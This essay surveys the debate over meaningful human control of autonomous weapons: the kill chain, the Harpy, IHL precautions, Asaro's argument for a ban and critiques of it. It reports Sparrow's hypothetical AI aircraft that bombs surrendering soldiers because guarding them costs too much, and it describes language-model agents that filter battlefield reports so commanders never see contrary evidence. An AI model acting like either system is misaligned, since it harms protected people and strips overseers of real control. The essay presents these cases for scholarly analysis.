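# Meaningful human control over weapons systems: Asaro's argument for a ban, Scharre's spectrums of autonomy, and the Geneva negotiations

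## How a weapon comes to attack a target, and what the law asks of the attacker

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Authors and states differ on exactly which weapons qualify. In 2013, campaigners proposed a standard for such weapons called meaningful human control, under which people must control the use of force in substance and not only in form. What that would require in practice is still disputed.

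Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody may take a human life in war without an informed and considered human decision about that life, and that states should therefore ban weapons that remove the decision. Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a different view in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They pointed out that militaries have built autonomy into weapons for over seventy years, and argued that a rule that covers weapons in wide and uncontroversial use has almost certainly missed what is new. Both positions depend on what happens between the detection of a target and its destruction, so it helps to follow one attack from start to finish.

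### One attack in six steps

An air force can clear a path through enemy air defences by destroying the radars that guide them. One weapon for this is the loitering munition, which flies over an area until it dives on a target. Some loitering munitions select their own targets. The usual example is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It launches from a canister on land or on a ship, flies a search pattern, detects a radar's emissions and crashes into the radar. According to IAI, the operator can launch it without knowing where the target is. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

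Military planners call the sequence of an attack the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and the service's 2026 summary of its doctrine keeps the same steps. The Air Force applies them to targets that turn up too late for the day's plan, such as a mobile radar that unexpectedly starts transmitting.

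*Find* means detecting something that might be a target. Commanders set out beforehand what matters and where to look. In an attack run by people, a surveillance aircraft might pick up the radar's signal and an analyst might flag it, whereas a Harpy detects the signal with its own seeker.

*Fix* means confirming what the object is and locating it precisely enough to attack. A staff with enough time can send another sensor to look at the spot. The Harpy has only its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target, so a matching signal is its only confirmation.

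*Track* means following the target until the attack, and going back a step or two if contact is lost. Machines do this routinely, even in weapons that no one would call autonomous.

The *target* step consists largely of checking and approval. Staff decide what effect they want and which weapon would produce it, and they estimate the damage to whatever is nearby. They consult the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the list of places the force must not strike. Then they obtain permission. According to the doctrine, *target* can be the longest of the six steps. In a Harpy attack, people can do this checking only before launch, and only for a class of radars within an area, not for the particular radar that the munition hits.

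*Engage* means confirming that the target is hostile and passing the order to whoever operates the weapon. The Harpy simply dives at the target. *Assess*, the last step, means finding out what the attack achieved and deciding whether to repeat it. People and other sensors have to do this, since the Harpy destroys itself in the attack.

A machine can therefore carry out most of the chain, and the argument is mainly about the target and engage steps, which Asaro would keep under human control. Steps can merge without the weapon being autonomous. The U.S. Air Force notes that when an armed aircraft detects its own target, find and fix can happen almost at once, and the target and engage steps may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. A remotely piloted drone also compresses the chain in this way, but its crew still looks at the target and decides whether to attack.

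### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The common shorthand for a person's place in this sequence comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the machine attacks without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the weapon is active. The labels concern the choice of target, so a drone that takes off and lands by itself still has a human in the loop if its crew decides on every shot.

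All three positions are possible against the same radar. A pilot who has located it can fire a HARM, an American missile that homes on radar emissions. Scharre and Horowitz class homing weapons of this kind as having a human in the loop, even if nobody can call the missile back, because a person picked out the target before firing. They base this on flight time. A HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless someone fires it at a radar already known to be there. A Harpy, with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, can search for at least 2.7 hours. The person who launches it knows what kind of thing it will attack but not which one, so by their definition the human is out of the loop. The two weapons differ in how long and how widely they can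 search, though the seeker in a loitering munition may be no more sophisticated than the one in a homing missile.

IAI also makes a smaller version, the Mini Harpy, which is harder to label. The defence publisher Janes describes its guidance as "man-in-the-loop". According to the company statement that Janes quotes, however, the munition detects a threat, locks on and attacks, while the operator can break off the attack at any stage. The human is in the loop if the operator has to confirm the radar before the munition attacks, and on the loop if the munition attacks unless somebody objects. The same hardware might allow either, depending on its settings and the crew's orders.

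### What the attacker must do

International humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, governs all of these attacks. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, gives its most detailed rules on attack. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but its two central principles, distinction and proportionality, also bind states as customary law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the existing rules as technology neutral and notes that states reaffirmed in 2019 that these rules apply to autonomous weapons.

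**Distinction** is the duty to attack only military targets. Article 48 states the basic rule, and Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one. An air-defence radar is clearly a military objective under Article 52, since it contributes to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The difficulty with a munition that homes in on signals is avoiding other sources of them, such as the radar at a civilian airport.

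**Proportionality** applies even when the target is clearly a lawful one. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no figure or formula for this. If the radar stands beside an apartment block, someone has to weigh the expected harm to the people inside against the military advantage of destroying the radar that day.

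Article 57 turns these limits into **precautions** that an attacker must take. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. Even after the decision, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

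A careful commander could do much of this before launching a Harpy. She could study which radars operate in the area and how many civilians live there, and send the munition only where the findings were reassuring. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet, because in two and a half hours the enemy can drive a mobile radar into a town. The seeker will detect the same signal as before, and no one can notice the change or call the weapon off. Article 57 does not specify whether an attacker may choose a weapon that leaves her unable to learn of changes that would require her to cancel the attack.

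Article 36 requires a legal review before a weapon reaches any commander. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Asaro reads "means or method" to cover an old, approved weapon newly fitted with autonomous targeting. He also doubts that reviewers could test such a system adequately, since they would have to anticipate how it behaves in situations its designers did not foresee.

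None of these provisions mentions autonomous weapons. In the *CNAS Primer on LAWS for UN Delegates* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) concluded that IHL does not specifically prohibit these weapons and that some uses would be lawful and others not. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defends the similar view that the core of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. That fits most of the treaty text. It also fits the Harpy, since using it over an empty desert raises different legal concerns from using it over a city. But it does not account for the ban on weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, which restricts the weapons themselves.

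### Rules written for people

The Protocol is written throughout on the assumption that a person does the thinking. It addresses those who plan and decide on attacks, and its tests refer to states of mind, including what an attacker expects and anticipates, what becomes apparent, and, in Article 50, doubt about whether a person is a civilian. Machines that attacked without further instruction already existed in 1977. Sea mines were old by then, and homing torpedoes dated from the Second World War. But a person had laid the mine in a known place or aimed the torpedo at a ship, so the law could treat the device as that person's instrument.

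The drafters also had a practical reason to write the treaty for people. Whether harm is excessive or a precaution is feasible depends on circumstances they could not list in advance, so the treaty leaves the assessment to whoever is there. For Asaro, the law consists of this duty to deliberate rather than a particular calculation.

Others accept the history but draw no legal requirement from it. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argued that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day perform it as well as humans or better. He quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the human-centred reading "merely a product of the history" of the law. The Protocol's wording does not settle the matter, because its drafters assumed that attackers would be human and so had no reason to say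 whether they must be.

### From a campaign to Geneva

The organised debate began in September 2009, when Asaro, Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In its mission statement, ICRAC asked states to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous unmanned systems and declared that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro set out a legal and moral basis for that demand in a 2012 article.

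The phrase *meaningful human control* came from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the Protocol's rule on weapons review. The group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. In April 2013, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) included that ban in a broader proposal that international law should oblige states to keep each individual attack under meaningful human control. The proposal thus covered what people must continue to do whatever machine they use, as well as which machines states may not have. That November, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked diplomats at what point control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful.

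The CCW is a United Nations treaty with 128 parties that restricts or bans particular conventional weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text.

The phrase "meaningful human control" became less specific as it spread among delegates. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, observed that Article 36 had asked for control over *individual attacks*, while others were dropping those words. Speakers could then mean control over attacks, weapon systems, or certain critical functions of a weapon, which are different demands. For example, an army may keep close control of its Harpies by deciding when and where to launch them, yet have no control over which radar one of them hits.

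The rest of the debate involves three questions that are easily confused, though answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the law requires a human to decide on each attack or only requires that each attack follow the rules. The second is where autonomy begins, for example whether the line belongs between the HARM and the Harpy. The third is what makes human control meaningful. An officer who approves fifty strikes from a list, with a few seconds for each, is in the loop. But she may have a much poorer idea of what will be hit than an officer outside the loop who sends a munition for ten minutes over a stretch of desert that she has studied for a week.

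## Asaro's first argument: the laws of war call for human judgement

Asaro holds that IHL already requires a human decision about each attack, although no provision states this. His 2012 article gives two arguments for that view. One appeals to due process, delegated authority and human dignity. In the other, which relies only on IHL, he examines what distinction and proportionality require of an attacker and concludes that a machine acting alone cannot comply.

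### Which weapons the argument covers

Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as an automated system that can initiate lethal force without a human operator, controller or supervisor making a "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" to use it. A system meets this definition if it automates either the target step or the engage step of the kill chain, independently of direct human control. It can automate the find, fix and track steps without being autonomous in this sense. The Harpy meets the definition, but the HARM does not.

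The parts of an autonomous weapon system can be in separate machines. A computer in one country could take images from a surveillance drone in another and direct a missile launched from a third. If no person decides on the strike, the whole arrangement is an autonomous weapon system.

It is less clear whether the definition covers supervised weapons. If a Mini Harpy attacks unless its operator objects, nobody has made a specific decision to attack, so the definition seems to cover it. But Asaro also gives a looser definition, which refers to systems working without "direct human supervision". He lists supervisory systems and missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty might exempt. His argument applies most clearly to unsupervised weapons.

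### The argument in steps

Asaro does not number his premises, but they run roughly as follows:

1. An attacker may kill in war only in accordance with IHL, including distinction and proportionality.
2. To apply those principles, the attacker has to interpret the situation and weigh lives against military aims. No fixed rule or formula gives the answer.
3. No known automated system can do this interpreting and weighing.
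4. Even a system that could do it would not satisfy the law, because the duty to consider the lives at stake belongs to human beings.
5. An autonomous weapon system starts lethal force without any human being having considered the lives at stake in that attack.
6. So attacks by such systems do not meet the requirements of IHL, and states should ban the systems by treaty.

Premise 3 is empirical and premise 4 is a matter of principle. Either is enough for the conclusion if the other premises hold, but they support different bans. If the only objection is that machines cannot yet make the required judgements, the ban should lapse once engineers build one that can. Asaro wants a permanent ban, so he needs premise 4.

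### A man on a roof

The second premise is easiest to doubt for distinction, because telling civilians from combatants looks like a classification task. Asaro notes that writers on autonomous weapons often call distinction "discrimination", the word psychologists and AI researchers use for such tasks. He uses his main example to argue that distinction is not a classification task.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so clothing does not settle who is a lawful target. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance with three tests, and an act must meet all of them to count as direct participation:

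- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- **Direct causation.** The act can reasonably be expected to cause that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated military operation that can.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

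Suppose an army convoy is approaching a village at dusk. A man in ordinary clothes stands on a roof beside the road, watches the convoy through binoculars and talks into a phone. A drone overhead can see but not hear him.

A man's phone call meets the threshold of harm if he is giving a convoy's position to a mortar crew, but not if he is telling his brother to keep the children indoors. He might instead be posting to a village chat group, in which case the answer depends on whether fighters read it.

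Causation is harder to judge, because the call does damage only through the shells the crew fires. A spotter who corrects the crew's aim over the next five minutes is plainly an integral part of the operation. Someone who reports the day's traffic every evening, for others to compile and perhaps use next month, probably is not. A man who has promised to call whenever a convoy passes, but lets the crew decide whether to fire, falls between these two cases.

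His call must also have a belligerent nexus. Perhaps soldiers from this army looted the village last week and he is calling armed neighbours to guard their houses. Under the guidance, harm done in defence against violence that IHL prohibits generally lacks that nexus. Even if he meets all three tests, he is a lawful target only while he participates, so an attacker would have to reassess his status once he has put the phone away and gone down to dinner.

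The tests require interpretation, partly because whoever applies them has to infer facts that the camera does not show, such as who is on the line. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives another example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals for personal gain but loses it if he steals to help the enemy, though the theft may look the same on video. Better sensors or an intercepted call would help establish such facts.

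They would not help decide what "integral part" covers. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the guidance to a civilian hacker who configures a group of AI agents and then leaves them to carry out attacks alone. The hacker's act is more than one causal step from the harm, and the paper finds that the integral-part test does not extend from the person to the machine. The hacker then falls by default into the same class as scientific researchers and weapons-factory workers, which the paper considers contrary to the guidance's purpose. A program that applied the tests literally would still classify the hacker this way.

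Asaro concludes that the tests are guidelines for a moral agent, not rules that one could simply program. The guidance itself describes the three tests more confidently, as together permitting "a reliable distinction". The example shows that someone or something has to exercise judgement, but not that it must be a human being. The example also concerns a person. An active air-defence radar raises few of these questions, which is one reason the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that target objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.

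### Proportionality without fixed values

Proportionality can be hard to judge even when the target is a radar. To automate the rule, a programmer would need something like "do not attack if *H* > *kA*", where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the anticipated military advantage, and *k* is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify.

A machine could estimate part of *H*. If there is a one-in-four chance that eight people are at home next to the radar, and the blast would kill anyone there, the expected number of deaths is two. But *A* has no natural unit, and the treaty gives no value for *k*. *A* also changes with the rest of the war. The ICRC discusses loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a larger air attack, and accepts that the attacker may assess each strike's advantage in light of the attack as a whole. Destroying the same radar is therefore worth a great deal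 an hour before the bombers arrive, but perhaps very little once their commander has cancelled the raid.

Asaro argues that these values are not just hard to measure. None of them is fixed, and the moral decisions that go into a proportionality judgement partly set them. On this view, better data would not reveal the value of *k*. A commander who refuses to risk two families for one radar is helping to settle what counts as excessive, and has to answer for it.

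Armed forces nevertheless use numbers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study that tests the targeting choices of language models, sets thresholds for acceptable civilian harm using the Non-combatant Casualty Value, a figure from American practice. Officers can set such a cap beforehand and a weapon could easily apply it, so part of the proportionality judgement can be computed. But people still choose the cap, and it does not account for the value of a particular target. A cap of five would permit four deaths to destroy a radar that no longer matters.

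### Arkin's ethical governor

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building the law into the weapon with software he called an "ethical governor". Programmers would translate IHL, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints. The governor would check each planned action against these constraints and block any action they prohibited.

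Arkin also argued that such machines might obey IHL better than soldiers. Soldiers make mistakes under stress, and some shoot because they are afraid. An army can accept losing a robot, so the robot can hold its fire when nobody would expect a soldier to take that risk.

The governor could easily store the rule that civilians are protected unless they participate directly. To apply it to the man on the roof, the governor needs a yes or no on whether he is participating, and the three tests don't settle this. If the rest of the system reports that his status is uncertain, the governor can withhold fire, as the legal presumption in favour of civilian status suggests. It could therefore be a useful safeguard, but it depends on another component to identify lawful targets.

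Asaro has two replies to the claim about better compliance. Remotely operated weapons already take soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear without automating the decision to fire. And if a machine can tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, the army can give the machine's assessment to the soldier, so its accuracy doesn't justify letting it fire.

The advisory reply matters because many arguments for autonomous weapons leave out the option of using the machine to advise people. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, imagines an officer fighting a just war who has to capture a position. In one case, the only troops available would probably attack civilians, while an advanced autonomous weapon would accurately distinguish civilians from combatants. In another, a disciplined company is available and the capture would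 prevent mass abuses, but the weapon is even more accurate than the company. Kahn concludes that the officer may use the weapon in the first case and must use it in the second. Asaro would ask why the disciplined company cannot go in with the machine's assessments on their screens. Advice would help less with troops who are willing to attack civilians, though the officer could keep the decision and send remotely operated weapons instead.

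### When advice is not enough

Sometimes there is no time for advice. Phalanx, a gun that has defended ships since 1980, searches, evaluates threats and fires without operator input during the engagement. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears six kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. Phalanx poses little problem for Asaro's argument, because its target is a missile and he leaves room to exempt such defences. Attacking a rocket crew that is about to fire on a town is a harder case, because the targets are people. Having a person press the button would not be enough for Asaro, who requires that the person have training, adequate information and enough time to deliberate. Without these, he writes, the person "may be no better than an automaton". He therefore has to accept that some attacks will not happen, including some that would have saved lives.

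Sari (2026), a lawyer at the University of Exeter, draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He argues that if human checking would be slow enough to eliminate the military advantage, the law permits an attacker to delegate verification of the target entirely to the system. This is permitted only if the system can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

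*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may have to act where the enemy is blocking communications, and faster than a commander can intervene. A drone whose communications are jammed cannot advise a commander. It can attack on its own or break off, and Asaro would have it break off. That is safer for civilians if no other attack follows. It is less clearly safer if the commander then shells the whole area with artillery, which may kill more people even though a human made the decision. According to the ICRC, an attacker may have to use another feasible weapon if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene. Comparing weapons by civilian harm could occasionally favour the autonomous one.

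The most awkward possibility for Asaro is that adding a person makes the result worse than the machine's alone. Suppose a machine assesses 900 civilians and 100 fighters, and marks 9 of the civilians and 90 of the fighters as targets. An officer reviews the list and removes 4 of the civilians and 20 of the fighters, which leaves 5 civilians in danger. But if the officer can also add targets, and adds 10 other civilians after mistaking them for fighters, 15 civilians are in danger, compared with 9 if the machine had acted alone.

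Much therefore depends on what the officer is allowed to do. If an attack requires both the machine's recommendation and the officer's consent, the officer can remove wrongful attacks from the machine's list but cannot add any. The drawback is that the 20 fighters escape, and some of them may go on to kill civilians. This version of the advisory reply holds even if the officer makes many mistakes, provided that the officer's presence does not lead the army to send the machine into places it would otherwise avoid. Experiments on how people use machine advice are evidence about how many wrongful attacks the officer would catch.

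Davidovic (2026), at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, raises a different problem in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. She considers agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data for a commander. Such an agent decides which sensors to task, which reports to trust and how to reconcile them. The commander still makes a decision, but bases it on information the agent has already interpreted. In the case of the roof, the commander might receive the words "probable spotter" and never learn that another report described the man as a worried parent. Davidovic argues that this makes human judgement ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where agents work. If she is right, an advisory system can keep the human decision that Asaro asks for while the machine does most of the judging.

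### What AI progress changes

In 2012 Asaro contrasted chess, where computers had succeeded, with law, which requires considering incompatible interpretations of a case and drawing insight from them. He knew of no program that could do this, and suspected that none ever would.

That is no longer true. Given the three Red Cross tests, a language model of late 2026 can produce arguments for and against treating the man on the roof as a participant, and identify which missing fact would decide the matter. In Davidovic's military example, a drone's video shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request fits neither. Older systems would tend to average or discard the conflicting data, whereas an agent could treat the discrepancy as significant and send another sensor to look. Davidovic mostly describes what such agents are suited to do, and says it is unclear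 how far armies have got with them. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the American defence department plans to use agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Only narrower doubts remain from the empirical premise. Sari notes that a weapon carries far less processing power than a headquarters. An enemy will also try to deceive the weapon, and its sensors may miss the phone call, though a human officer looking at the same video cannot hear the call either. These are serious obstacles to reliable use, but they concern how well a particular system performs in a particular place rather than whether a machine can interpret at all.

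The position on proportionality is less clear. Sari reports near universal agreement that it is among the hardest rules to apply, and that current AI is not sophisticated enough to make the value judgements involved. The works he cites for this date from 2016 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Asaro also objected in 2012 that nobody had a metric for a machine's compliance with the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* attempts one by comparing models' targeting choices with legal norms. A high score would show that a model's choices match the norms as the researchers encoded them, but it would not show that the model would fight lawfully.

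The premise of principle does not depend on how well machines perform. Asaro writes that there is "no measure of performance" at which he would accept a machine as a replacement for the human. O'Connell argues similarly in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that even if engineers made learning systems predictable, the missing human conscience would remain "an insurmountable barrier". If a machine weighed every case better than the best military lawyer, the claim that machines cannot do the work would be false, but the objection of principle would remain. As AI improves, the case for a permanent ban comes to depend on that principle alone.

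### Is the rule already in the law?

Lawyers writing in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether IHL contains such a principle. The ICRC's position is close to Asaro's. It holds that the rules on attack presuppose human judgement about the specific context, and that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks. Yet it does not conclude that every autonomous weapon is illegal. In its view, the commander can make the judgement when she activates the weapon, if she considers every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period. If she sends a Harpy over desert where she has good reason to expect only enemy radars, she has considered all of its possible targets in advance.

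One can accept the principle but reject the fifth premise, that no human being has considered the lives at stake. To justify a ban on all autonomous weapons, Asaro has to add that a human must consider the lives at stake in the particular attack, rather than in a class of possible attacks.

Sari gives him some support on that point, arguing that the duty in Article 57 to verify a target applies to the specific person or object the attacker will hit. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. With a Harpy, the operator decides before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but only the munition can confirm the particular radar to attack, by matching its signal against a stored library.

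Sari argues from this that anyone who says legal assessments may never be delegated to a machine must either treat every autonomous weapon as unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states do, or accept that machines may carry out part of the assessment. He accepts the latter, since nothing in Article 57 reserves verification to humans. A machine can apply the rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low. People would still have to choose the confidence threshold, and national practice varies. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty.

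The ICRC can partly escape this dilemma by answering that matching a radar signal is one of the technical tasks it already allows. That answer is plausible for a radar, because the signal is very nearly what makes the object a lawful target, but not for the man on the roof, because no sensor reading comes close to establishing his status.

Other recent work that Sari cites divides along similar lines. Sadjad Soltanzadeh (2026) argues that it is logically impossible to delegate the obligation to respect legal norms to a machine, however capable. Damian Copeland (2025) finds that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" clearly imply human thought, so a state may treat the functions they describe as legally reserved for people. Tomasz Zurek and Tom van Engers (2026) reply in effect that the quality of the decision-making matters, not who or what does it. State practice had not settled the question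 by 2020, when Jensen surveyed it and found that the parties to the CCW had not acknowledged any legal requirement of human involvement in selecting and engaging targets.

Sari and Asaro disagree about what kind of duty verification is. Sari reads it as a duty that is met as long as the work gets done, in the way that a driver who must keep her brakes in order can leave the work to a garage or a machine. Asaro thinks the person must do it herself, just as a witness summoned by a court cannot send a recording made by someone better informed. Article 57 names the people who owe the duty but does not specify how much of it they must perform in person. On the text alone Sari has the better case, because a rule that binds a person does not normally forbid her to use tools.

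Asaro is more careful about existing law than his conclusion suggests. He calls human review before lethal force a moral requirement and, "in many important instances", a legal one. A treaty could make it a legal requirement in every instance, but states would need reasons to adopt such a treaty that do not depend on the Protocol of 1977 already requiring human review.

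## Asaro's second argument: authority to kill cannot be delegated to a machine

Asaro argues for such a treaty from the human rights to life and due process. He concludes that nobody with authority to kill may delegate it to a machine. Because people hold these rights in peace as well as in war, the argument applies to police, border guards and prison guards as well as armies, though he developed it mainly for war.

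### From the right to life to a duty

Suppose an army guards an ammunition depot with a sentry machine that fires on anyone who crosses the inner fence at night. A boy climbs over to fetch his dog. A human guard with the same orders could hear the boy shout, see that he is a child, and conclude that the orders were not written with a case like his in mind.

The right to life has exceptions, but human rights law forbids states to take life arbitrarily. For Asaro, a killing is arbitrary unless someone capable of moral reasoning has determined that the grounds for it hold in this case. The sentry does not act at random, since it treats everyone who crosses the fence alike, but the boy's death would still be arbitrary by this test. So would the death of a saboteur who crossed the same fence an hour later.

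Lawyers usually describe due process by its procedures, such as a hearing before an impartial judge, but Asaro focuses on what he thinks the procedures are for. He argues that because no legislator can foresee every case, a person facing a rule has a right to question it, and whether it suits the circumstances, before someone who can understand the question, which the boy facing the sentry cannot do.

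In late 2026 an engineer could connect the sentry to a language model that hears the boy, questions him and lets him go. Asaro would still object, because he holds that human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice", so that even a machine that always reached the right verdict would not be doing justice.

Asaro gives little argument for this. His evidence is that most attempts to automate administrative justice have made it worse, but that is a point about performance, which he rejects as the test. The finality of killing supports his claim better. A driver can contest a speed camera's fine before a magistrate, so the camera leaves due process more or less intact. Nobody can appeal after a fatal shot, so if people have a right to human review, the review has to come before the shot.

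Asaro draws the remaining premise from the military chain of command, in which a human holds both the authority to use force and the responsibility for it at every level, from commander-in-chief to private. A commander may delegate the judgment of whether force is appropriate, but only to another person who can bear responsibility for it, and she must oversee that person. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so Asaro concludes that individuals and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority or the capability to initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. Because the duty covers capability as well as authority, the army would breach it by switching the sentry on, even if nobody ever crossed the fence.

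### Sparrow's responsibility gap

It is not obvious why a machine's inability to bear responsibility matters if the commander can bear it instead. Asaro relies here on a problem now known as the responsibility gap, which his ICRAC co-founder Robert Sparrow had set out in *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons. The AI is working properly and has detected that the soldiers want to surrender, but it attacks anyway, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who could be charged when there is no human pilot.

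The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it will also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom nobody blames for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less the commanding officer controls what happens, and at some point, Sparrow thinks, it becomes unfair to blame her. The machine itself could be held responsible only if people could punish it, and only something that can suffer is fit to be punished. A machine that could suffer would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of keeping soldiers out of danger.

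Child soldiers raise a similar difficulty. A child with a rifle makes decisions that no commander fully controls, but the child cannot be held fully responsible for them. Sparrow expects the same to be true of advanced weapons for the foreseeable future. An army that uses such weapons must either hold nobody responsible for some deaths or punish officers for acts they could not control.

This gap is too narrow to support Asaro's argument. Sparrow says the autonomous weapons of 2007 resembled other long-range weapons that can go astray, and an officer who sends a Harpy over a city is responsible for what it hits. Sparrow's argument begins to apply when a machine acts on beliefs and goals it has formed itself. The language-model agents Davidovic describes come closer to this because they choose intermediate steps that no programmer wrote and no commander sees, but they still work towards a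 goal that somebody gave them.

Others deny that even advanced machines must create a gap. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the report of an ICRC expert meeting held in Geneva in March 2014, includes a comparison by Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth of the British chain of command for Second World War bombers, Reaper drones and a future autonomous weapon. Lee argued that if a machine replaced the Reaper crew, the crew's moral responsibility would pass to the people above them, up to the prime minister, adding to the responsibility those people already have. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, doubted that anyone would enforce this and warned, "If everyone is responsible, no one is responsible." He said an officer would plead that she had authority to use the system and had trusted the experts, each programmer would have written only part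 of the code, and states do not face criminal charges.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose closing the responsibility gap by having someone of high enough standing agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". This deals with half of Sparrow's dilemma, because a volunteer can hardly complain that being held responsible is unfair. It does less for the families of the dead. Sparrow thinks an army owes them both the name of someone responsible and the reasons for the killing, and a general who can give her name may not know why the machine attacked.

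In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman are less troubled by the gap. They doubt that courts will manage to hold the last person who gave an order responsible. Judges would either excuse anyone who had reasonably trusted the design or adopt a strict liability standard that might never be used in practice. But they regard criminal trials as only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and would not give up a weapon that spared civilians just so that someone could be put on trial.

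Lee's answer also weakens Asaro's argument. If the commander remains fully responsible, it is hard to say that she has delegated anything, because she has simply used a weapon. The premise about command applies only if the machine takes over her decision and she does not keep the responsibility. She plainly keeps it when she uses a weapon as simple as the Harpy, so the premise adds little to Asaro's case against such weapons, which rests on the claim that a human must judge each attack.

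### Why a human in the process is not enough

Asaro calls human involvement in a lethal decision necessary but not sufficient. The person must also have time to deliberate, training and adequate information, and must be accountable for the result. He gives the example of someone with little training who sits at a screen, verifying one target after another and pressing a button to authorise each attack. Although a human is in the loop for every strike, Asaro does not accept any of these authorisations as a proper human decision.

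The conditions match how people assign blame. Asaro gives no figures, but suppose the screen shows 60 targets in an eight-hour shift, which gives the operator eight minutes for each. With 600 targets she has 48 seconds, and few people would hold her fully responsible for missing a sign that a house was full of children. Sparrow's responsibility gap then returns, even though a human approved every attack. Sparrow noticed a version of this problem in fighter aircraft, where a computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot who trusted it is to blame.

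Asaro places much of the blame in such cases on whoever designed and fielded the system, since they made poor decisions likely. He also anticipates the objection that soldiers often decide no better than machines. He replies that armies can reduce a person to the level of a machine by rushing her, but that this is no reason to lower the standard.

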